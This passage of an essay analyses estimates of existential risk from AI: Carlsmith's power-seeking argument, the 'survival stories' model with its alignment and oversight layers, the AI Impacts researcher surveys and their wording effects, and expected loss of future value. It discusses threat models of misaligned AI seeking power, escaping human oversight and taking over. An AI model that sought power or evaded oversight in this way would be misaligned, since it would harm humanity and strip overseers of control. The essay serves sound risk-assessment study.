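The two results describe different events. The direct question allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and doesn't require any particular route. It also assumes AGI, which the superforecasters thought half as likely as APS systems by 2070. Dividing their six-step estimate by the probability that APS systems arrive gives 1% / 80%, or about 1.3%, compared with 6% on the direct question. The same calculation for Carlsmith's original figure gives 5.1% / 65%, or 7.9%. The superforecasters therefore seem far less worried than Carlsmith on the six-step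 question but nearly as worried on the direct one. The 1.3% is the fairer comparison because it uses his deadline and steps.

Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He conceded that if higher figures from them would have raised his estimate, lower ones ought to reduce it at least a little.

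### A chain made of ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four stories in which humanity survives:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
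- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each story succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed, then

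P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imagined people.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
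| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A "hesitant pessimist" gives every story between 5% and 25%, which leads to a P(doom) of 32% to 81%. (The published lower end is 24%, apparently a slip.)

The table uses hypothetical forecasters to show how sensitive the result is. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) below 5%, that person must then be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work.

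Cappelen and colleagues' 5% is hardly comparable to Carlsmith's. It has no calendar deadline, since they consider "a few thousand years". At a constant hazard, Carlsmith's 5% over 49 years would become about 96% over 3,000 years. That conversion isn't a credible forecast, but it illustrates how different the two windows are. Cappelen and colleagues also use different endpoints. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

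Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's product too low, while leaving out a way to survive makes the survival-stories product too high. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add a layer for "other survival stories". A layer with a 20% chance of working would cut every P(doom) in the table by a fifth.

### Which steps match

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table mapping Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims, and describes the two sets as closely related but not identical. For example, Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than $1 trillion of damage, but the review's claim about power-seeking requires only that some capable, misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals. The second event is more likely, so a probability for one doesn't apply to the other.

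The survival stories are harder to match.

| Survival-stories step | Nearest steps in Carlsmith | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau fails | Step 1 | Partial. Both ask whether dangerous AI is possible, but Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and the plateau must also rule out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity |
| Cultural plateau fails | Parts of steps 2, 4 and 5 | Poor. Governments could ban systems that companies have strong incentives to build, before or after a disaster |
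| Alignment fails | Step 3 and part of step 4 | Partial. Step 3 is about how hard alignment is, not whether it fails |
| Oversight fails | The rest of step 4, and step 5 | Fair, if the steps are taken together |
| None | Step 6 | No match. The definition of "destroy" does this job |

Carlsmith's first two steps, which multiply to 52%, come closest to the premise that AI becomes extremely powerful. His last four, which multiply to 9.9%, come closest to the premise that such AI destroys humanity. The moderate optimist gives each premise 25%. Their final figures are similar, at 5.1% for Carlsmith and 6.25% for the moderate optimist, but Carlsmith gives about twice the probability to AI becoming extremely powerful and less than half the probability to such AI destroying humanity.

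Moving a single step from one chain to the other causes further trouble. Suppose the moderate optimist wants a better figure for the failure of oversight and borrows the 40% from Carlsmith's fifth step, since both concern whether people can stop misaligned AI. The result is

25% × 50% × 40% = 5%,

where 25% is the chance that both plateaus fail and 50% the chance that alignment fails. But Carlsmith's 40% assumes that misaligned systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. The oversight step assumes only that powerful AI exists and that its goals are dangerous. The borrowed figure therefore has to include the chance of getting from there to the trillion dollars, which Carlsmith puts at 65%:

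25% × 50% × (65% × 40%) = 3.25%.

Ignoring the condition makes the answer too high by a factor of about 1.5. Even the corrected figure is approximate, because Carlsmith's third step isn't quite the same as a failure of alignment.

Carlsmith had to make a similar adjustment between two versions of his own argument. The appendix to his report shortens the chain to three steps by leaving out the step on incentives and merging the last three. The probability that alignment is much harder then falls from 40% to 35%, because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build the systems. The two figures are consistent if he gave alignment a 15% chance of being much harder without such incentives, since 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%.

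### Whether many steps push the answer down

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* criticises the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of his passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low initial probability may have been reasonable, but criticises Silver for keeping the later stages at 50% each, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

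Carlsmith says the problem could affect his estimate in three ways. Forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, they may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and the conclusion can be true even if a step is false. The effect of that reluctance grows with the number of steps. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 12.5% from Carlsmith's three-step version, 6.25% from the four survival stories and 1.6% from his six steps.

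In reply, Carlsmith argues that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong together. His three-step version also gives about 5%, but this is a weak check because, as he admits, he was used to thinking in six steps by then. Another commenter on his draft said that good forecasters often split questions this way because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many alternative routes to an event can have the opposite effect and make it look too likely.

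In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, regardless of the number of steps. Carlsmith's steps address whether humanity avoids a catastrophe by 2070, but Lifland would rather ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing lowers estimates because it counts a world that reaches 2070 unharmed but still in danger as a success.

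None of this explains the most extreme disagreement about Carlsmith's chain. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. Raising each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by five percentage points lifts his product only from 5.1% to 8.4%. Timelines don't explain the gap either, because if APS systems are feasible by 2070, Soares's figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe and Carlsmith's three-step figures imply 7%. Soares counted a broader range of AI systems as dangerous, so his 85% and Carlsmith's 65% for the first step don't measure quite the same thing, but they disagree mainly about the other two steps.

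## Question wording, answer format and the choice of average

Two questions about the same outcome, causes and time window can produce different estimates if their wording or answer format differs. The published figure also depends on which average the organisers choose. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers are the closest thing to an experiment on these effects, because the organisers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and have run nearly the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

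### Three wordings in 2023

In October 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, and nearly all of them answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

The general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome, with no deadline. About half of the respondents saw it. A quarter saw a loss-of-control wording, in which the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the general wording with "within the next 100 years" added. These are the results that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports:

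| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### A higher number for a narrower outcome

The loss-of-control outcome is a special case of the general one, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no one contradicted themselves.

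The gap between the medians is so large partly because people tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents answer 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% with the general wording and 51% with the loss-of-control wording, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median.

The two groups contained different people, so chance could explain some of the gap in the means, but probably not all of it. Given how widely the answers varied, two groups with the same average view would differ by this much in this direction in fewer than 1 in 200 surveys. The loss-of-control wording also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7% for the general wording, with about 150 people in each group.

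The loss-of-control wording may have raised answers by naming a vivid cause. People sometimes judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. Respondents who saw the general wording had to think of possible causes themselves, and some may not have thought of many.

The wording mentions "human inability to control" AI as if it were a fact, so some respondents may also have taken it as given and estimated only the chance that disaster follows. Someone who sees a 40% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 25% chance that this loss of control would end in extinction or disempowerment, would answer 25% on that reading and 10% on the intended one. The effect of this misreading can't be separated from the effect of a vivid cause using the published results.

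The two wordings can't be used to convert an estimate of AI risk in general into one for loss of control alone. Dividing the loss-of-control mean by the general mean should give the share of AI risk that comes from loss of control, but it gives 120%. To estimate that share, the organisers would have to ask the same people both questions, or ask them to divide the risk among causes, as Clarke and colleagues did.

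### The 100-year limit

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to chance, so the deadline probably had a small effect.

The researchers' mean estimate was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no deadline. Taken literally, these means put 89% of all the risk from AI in the next 100 years. This doesn't fit a constant hazard rate, under which a 14.4% risk over 100 years would grow to 27% over 200 years and 54% over 500, and eventually approach 100%.

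The researchers may have believed that the danger is concentrated in this century. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so most of them would expect humanity to have lived with such systems for decades by 2123. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline and reported a general sense of how dangerous AI is, in which case they might have given almost the same answer for a window of 20 years.

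Under both interpretations, a reader can convert a researcher's estimate without a deadline to a 100-year estimate by reducing it by about a tenth. Neither justifies converting it to an estimate for 2050 or 2070, because the survey gives no information about how the risk is spread within the century.

### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Besides the median and the mean, forecasters sometimes use a third average for skewed answers like the researchers', the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. To combine n people's answers, multiply their odds together, take the nth root and turn the result o back into a probability:

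o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o).

Suppose ten people answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The mean is 18.4%, and the two highest answers contribute 14 percentage points of that. The geometric mean of odds is 6.1%. The median and mean happen to be close to those in the real survey.

The table shows how the averages respond when some people change their answers.

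| Change | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| Both people who said 5% say 10% | 10% | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| The person who said 0.1% says one in a million | 5% | 3.2% | 18.4% |
| The person who said 90% says 99% | 5% | 7.7% | 19.3% |

The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but it can double when two people in the middle change their answers slightly. Changing one answer from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the mean but can halve the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone using it has to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice of that number can determine the result.

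The mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median suit different purposes. The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the ten people is right but has no idea which. It is also the only one of the three for which the averages for separate causes add up to the average for the total. The geometric mean of odds responds sensibly to shared evidence, because a discovery that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the group's odds. The median is the hardest for a small group of extreme respondents to distort.

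Converting a mean into a median, or the reverse, requires the individual answers. In 2023 the researchers' mean was 3.2 times their median for the general wording but 1.9 times for loss of control, mainly because the medians differed. Comparisons between groups should therefore use the same average for both. The researchers' median of 5% for the general wording is 13 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, but using the researchers' mean instead would raise that ratio to 43.

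Medians from small groups are also uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the XPT's AI experts, whose median was 3%. If the organisers had drawn a different sample of similar experts, the median would probably have fallen within that range. The researchers' 5% is well inside it, even though their question covered more outcomes and had no deadline.

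### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results.

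For the general wording, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small change in the answers can double a median, as the ten-person example shows, so the doubling doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become twice as worried. For the three wordings together, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% from 1,489 answers, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10%. Pooling the 2023 answers in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6% and a share of about 47%, so researchers had become somewhat more worried.

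If the general wording averaged 18.3% and all three wordings averaged 18.2%, the loss-of-control and 100-year wordings must have averaged about 18% together, compared with about 17% in 2023. The combined figure doesn't show whether the loss-of-control wording again got the highest answers or how much the 100-year limit affected answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median, general wording | Mean, general wording | Median, loss of control | Mean, loss of control |
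|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | *Only in the combined figure* | *Only in the combined figure* |

The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. According to Portfolio, the organisers also think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on.

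### How the form of the answer changes it

Nearly every respondent in 2023 also answered a question that assumed AI will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as for the general wording, but the mean was lower, at 9%.

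One would expect the question that asked people to allocate points among outcomes to produce a higher figure than the general wording, because it assumed that very advanced AI exists and its worst category was at least as broad. Perhaps people give fewer points to disasters when they also have to allocate points to good outcomes. But the format can't be the full explanation, since the two questions had similar means in 2022, 14% and 15.7%. By 2023 the mean had fallen on one question and risen slightly on the other, so the two questions showed opposite trends in researchers' worry.

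Ezra Karger and colleagues, who also organised the XPT, found the largest known effect of answer format in a survey of the public. College graduates estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If the researchers' 5% fell by the same factor, it would become about 1 in 20 million.

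The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone who answers in percentages will usually pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. In the "1 in X" format, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in 100. Someone who reads the lightning example may also reason that human extinction must be less likely than a lightning death and choose a number on that basis. This could correct a careless answer, but it could also make a considered one too low, because the odds of being killed by lightning are not evidence about AI.

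The researchers' answers may be less sensitive than the public's. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% meant a minuscule chance, it would be unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. Grace also expects that if examples of rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who had thought longer about the question would have come across some and lowered theirs. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI instead gave similar or slightly higher figures than the others. She notes that, to her knowledge, the experiment has been done only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

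The argument about rounding counts against the idea that people believe in a tiny probability but report it inaccurately. It is weaker against the possibility that many people have no settled belief until asked, and then form one from cues in the question. Such a person could sincerely answer 5% on one form and one in a million on another. The comparison with people who had thought more about the subject is also hard to interpret, because worry may have led them to think about it.

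Other formats don't produce a probability. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when answering in their own words. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Neither share can be converted into a probability estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily name a different main worry, and could either agree or disagree that such a catastrophe is "plausible".

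### Wording effects on arrival dates

Answer format also affects the arrival dates used to convert between conditional and overall estimates. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability that AI would be able to do every task by certain years, while others gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The first format produced a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second a 50% chance within 17 years.

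The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" mattered even more. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap to show how much framing affects expert surveys. The gap narrowed to 56 years in the fourth survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098.

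Beckstead's 15% chance of catastrophe, given AGI, converts to very different overall estimates depending on which question supplies the chance of AGI. Multiplying it by the 50% chance for all tasks by 2047 gives 7.5%. For all occupations, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. A straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047, so the product is about 2.3%, less than a third as high. Beckstead defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, which would fit either question.

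To combine the dates, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps need judgement. A group's date for a 50% chance therefore partly reflects the analysts' decisions.

### Whether the survey exaggerates the risk

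When the 2023 survey results came out in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes that picture. Critics mainly argue that the question inflates the numbers, either because people can't express tiny probabilities or because the outcome is too vague. They also argue that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part.

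AI Impacts largely concedes that the question is vague. It combines extinction with disempowerment, so the organisers don't know how much of the probability belongs to each. Grace thinks literal extinction may be a small part of it, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments and, in her experience, AI researchers worry more about outcomes other than extinction. Headlines that dropped "disempowerment" therefore exaggerated the finding.

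The organisers have a stronger reply to concerns about who took part. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The median would still have been 5% even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median among people who had thought about these effects little or very little was also 5%.

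That last result could also mean that 5% is what respondents write for something that seems unlikely but possible, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. The check shows that committed worriers didn't produce the median, but not that the median reflects a considered view. It's also unclear how the 85% who never replied would have answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, rather than worried ones, are over-represented. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond than others and gave higher estimates of the risk, which suggests that a fuller sample might have been more worried.

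In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two of the conferences used by AI Impacts about the long-run effects of advanced AI. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team changed the wording of many questions. The lower figure could therefore come from the wording or from a different set of respondents. Even so, 2% is much closer to 5% than to the one-in-millions answers that the public gave in Karger's format.

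## Expected loss of future value as a common unit

The AI Impacts survey treats extinction or severe disempowerment as a yes-or-no outcome. A researcher who expects AI systems to take over and leave people with about half of what they could have had must either count that future fully or leave it out. An estimate of the expected loss of future value counts it as half of a total loss.

To make such an estimate, list the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen. Give each outcome a probability p and a value v, which is the share of the best achievable future that it retains. The best achievable future has a value of 1, and extinction usually has a value of 0. Each outcome loses 1 − v, and the expected loss L is the sum of those losses, each multiplied by its probability:

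L = Σ p·(1 − v).

For example, someone might estimate a 10% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of a future worth 40% as much as the best one, and a 70% chance of the best future. The expected loss, L, is then 10% + (20% × 0.6) = 22%.

### An example with Christiano's figures

Christiano's 2023 estimates suit this method because the three parts of his 46% for a ruined future don't overlap, which leaves 54% for all other futures. He didn't assign values to the outcomes, so the values in the table are illustrative.

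| Outcome | Probability | All bad outcomes worth 0 | Some bad outcomes keep value | Good outcomes also fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | v = 0, loss 22% | v = 0.3, loss 15.4% | v = 0.3, loss 15.4% |
| Mass death without takeover | 9% | v = 0, loss 9% | v = 0, loss 9% | v = 0, loss 9% |
| Other irreversible harm | 15% | v = 0, loss 15% | v = 0.5, loss 7.5% | v = 0.5, loss 7.5% |
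| None of these | 54% | v = 1, loss 0% | v = 1, loss 0% | v = 0.5, loss 27% |
| **Expected loss, L** | | **46%** | **31.9%** | **58.9%** |

The same set of probabilities can give an expected loss, L, of anywhere from about 32% to 59%, depending on the value assigned to each outcome. The value of the good outcomes matters most because they are the most likely. Lowering it by 0.1 adds 5.4 percentage points to L, while lowering the value of takeover by 0.1 adds 2.2. Most arguments about AI catastrophe concern takeover, and few people who publish a P(doom) say how good they expect the future to be if doom is avoided.

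Each value is also an average over very different futures. Christiano thought most people would die in about half of takeovers, so a value of 0.3 for takeover could be the average of 0 for those cases and 0.6 for the rest.

### From Bostrom's definition to expected value

Bostrom's definition of existential risk already compares the future with humanity's potential, but an event either meets the definition or doesn't. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) argue that this all-or-nothing test fails in some cases. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But it's odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because the loss wasn't permanent.

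They concluded that potential "isn't binary" and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, the takeover counts even if humanity eventually escapes. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the remaining value.

Two events can each destroy at least 90% of the future's expected value at the time and still differ greatly in absolute loss. Suppose the expected value of the future is 0.5, on a scale where the best achievable future is 1. A regime then takes over, leaving a 10% chance of getting back to 0.5 and otherwise a worthless future. The takeover reduces the expected value from 0.5 to 0.05, a loss of 45 percentage points. If the chance of recovery later disappears, the expected value falls from 0.05 to 0, a loss of five points.

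Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that lowers the expected value of humanity's future by more than a fraction α of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

She also argues that "potential" is best understood as expected value. If potential meant the best future still possible, hardly any event would reduce it, because a tiny chance of recovery nearly always remains. If it meant what humanity would achieve by acting as well as possible, dictatorships wouldn't count as losses of potential, since they are catastrophic because humanity doesn't act that way.

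L includes every loss, however small, with no threshold for a "large fraction". It measures loss against the best achievable future, whereas these two definitions measure it against the future people currently expect.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill develops this approach most fully in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. The series assigns a value of 0 to extinction without a morally valuable successor and a value of 1 to a "best feasible future", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

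The essays define the values in between through gambles. If a guaranteed future under AI rule seems exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, it has a value of 0.3. The comparison is about which prospect is better, so someone can accept the value and still think it wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

MacAskill and Trammell split the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving, S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a future of nearly zero value, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The expected value is approximately S × F, so

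L = 1 − S × F.

In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill says his views are close to a chance of survival above 80% and a value below 10% given survival. The second row of the table uses exactly 80% and 10%, as he does in his example. The first and third rows use other combinations from the essays.

| Surviving, S | Flourishing, F | Chance of existential catastrophe | L |
|---|---|---|---|
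| 65% | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

These three people's ranking by P(doom) is the reverse of their ranking by expected loss (L), so the person who gives the lowest probability of catastrophe has the highest expected loss.

The 92% loss is also hard to divide between causes. Preventing every catastrophe without improving the future that follows would gain 20% × 10% = 2 percentage points. Making the future ideal without reducing the risk would gain 80% × 90% = 72. Gaining the other 18 points would require both, so catastrophe accounts for either 2 or 20 of the 92 points, depending on whether those 18 are attributed to it.

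MacAskill and Trammell leave out the chance that humanity survives the centuries after 2100. They assume that nobody can affect it, so it doesn't change their comparison. Including a 50% chance would lower the expected value in the second row from 8% to 4% and raise L to 96%.

### How low the value of a surviving future could be

Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for a low F rests partly on the idea that value is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that does badly on one factor loses most of its value, however well it does on the others. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each averages 0.5. With five factors, the average value of the future is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. Relative to that future, the expected loss is about 93%.

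A single mistake could have this effect even in a world that nearly everyone likes. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any one time, war has ended and nature has been restored. If value grows with the number of good lives, and humanity could have filled a galaxy with them, this future might be worth almost nothing on the scale. Other possible mistakes include mistreating digital minds and locking in values before people have thought carefully about them.

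These arguments make a low F plausible, but the toy model can't support a particular number, because its authors chose the factors and assumed they were independent. The common-sense utopia would be worth more than 0.5 on what they call an easygoing view, on which it matters mainly that people are free and get the lives they want.

### Threshold questions

Bensinger's survey also asked about lost value, but it asked for the probability that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, while L is the average size of the loss. One person might expect extinction with a probability of 10% and otherwise the best future. Another might be certain of a future worth 60% of the best one. If "drastically less" means losing more than half, the first would answer 10% and the second 0%, but their expected losses are 10% and 40%.

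An answer to a threshold question still sets limits on L. Let T be the probability of losing at least a share d of the value. If no future is worse than extinction or better than the best feasible one, then

T × d ≤ L ≤ T + (1 − T) × d.

The lower limit assumes that every drastic loss is as small as the threshold allows and that no value is lost in any other future. The upper limit assumes that every drastic loss is total and that every other future loses just less than the threshold. For someone who answers 30%, L is between 15% and 65% if "drastically" means losing at least half, and between 27% and 93% if it means losing at least nine-tenths. The question didn't specify a share, so a reader can't tell which range applies.

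The two kinds of estimate agree only if nearly all likely futures have a value close to either 0 or 1. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that the same assumption is needed to justify Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is to focus exclusively on existential risk. They reject the assumption. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, explains that what gets locked in during the coming century could leave the future anywhere between worthless and excellent.

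A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that most harmful lock-ins might leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and would then be existential catastrophes. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. If the reply is right, a threshold question loses little information. Suppose every future is worth either less than 0.1 or more than 0.9, and there is a 20% chance of the bad kind. L is then between 18% and 28%.

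### How few estimates use the unit

Michael Aird, who began collecting existential risk estimates in 2020, recalled only a few that gave the share of the future's possible value that humanity would realise, or the share it would lose in expectation because of AI. MacAskill's later figures imply an expected loss (L) above 90%, but they cover all causes, so they don't show how much of the loss he attributes to AI.

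### Disagreement about what is valuable

L combines a forecast with a moral judgement, and a reader who sees only the total can't separate them. If two people accepted all of Christiano's probabilities and disagreed only about whether a takeover is worth 0 or 0.9, their estimates of L would differ by almost 20 percentage points.

Different moral views can assign extremely different values to the same future. Suppose future beings live in constant bliss, without friendship, knowledge or freedom. The value of this future might be close to 1 if only conscious experience matters, but close to 0 if those other goods are essential. Similarly, a future with a small population living very long, happy lives would lose nearly all value if only total wellbeing counts, but might score well on views that also give weight to average wellbeing. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists accommodating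 several value systems among the general challenges in studying existential risk.

One reply is that endpoints such as Ord's already depend on such judgements, and publishing v makes them visible. The dispute about whether peaceful disempowerment is an existential catastrophe then becomes a disagreement about one number. Authors can also publish their probabilities and values separately, so that readers can substitute their own values.

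That works only for people whose moral views allow them to rank every pair of prospects. On some views, certain futures are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, and a person who holds such a view cannot give a value for v. MacAskill and his co-authors set these views aside without calling them unreasonable.

### The choice of baseline

Critics can also object to measuring loss against the best possible future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that with this baseline, merely failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They also find it more natural to speak of events than of things that never happen.

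The expected future can serve as the baseline for judging a single event, but not for calculating a total, because the average loss measured against it is always zero. In the table's second scenario, the future has an expected value of 0.681. A takeover that left a future worth 0.3 would destroy 56% of that, enough to count as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. In the third scenario, the expected value is only 0.411, so the same takeover would destroy 27% and wouldn't count.

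One could instead measure loss against the value people would expect the future to have if no catastrophe occurred, which is 0.5 in the third scenario. A takeover worth 0.3 then keeps 60% of the baseline, and the other irreversible harms keep all of it. The expected loss is (22% × 0.4) + 9% = 17.8%, less than a third of the 58.9% calculated from the best future. This baseline seems better for AI catastrophe estimates because it excludes shortfalls that would have happened anyway. But it gives a low expected loss from catastrophe for anyone who is pessimistic about ordinary futures.

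The baseline also depends on whether aliens exist, because extinction would lose less value than it seems to if another civilisation eventually used some of the resources that humanity left behind. MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, so a future in which an AI system filled space with worthless structures and kept aliens out would be worth less than 0. For such comparisons, they prefer to set the zero point at a takeover of that kind, which shifts every other value.

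### What AI successors are worth

Treating human extinction as a total loss assumes that nothing valuable follows it. Greaves notes that AI systems could replace humanity without catastrophe if they shared its morally important qualities of intelligence and sentience. Even systems that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. MacAskill and Trammell think a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to have a value of exactly zero on many moral views.

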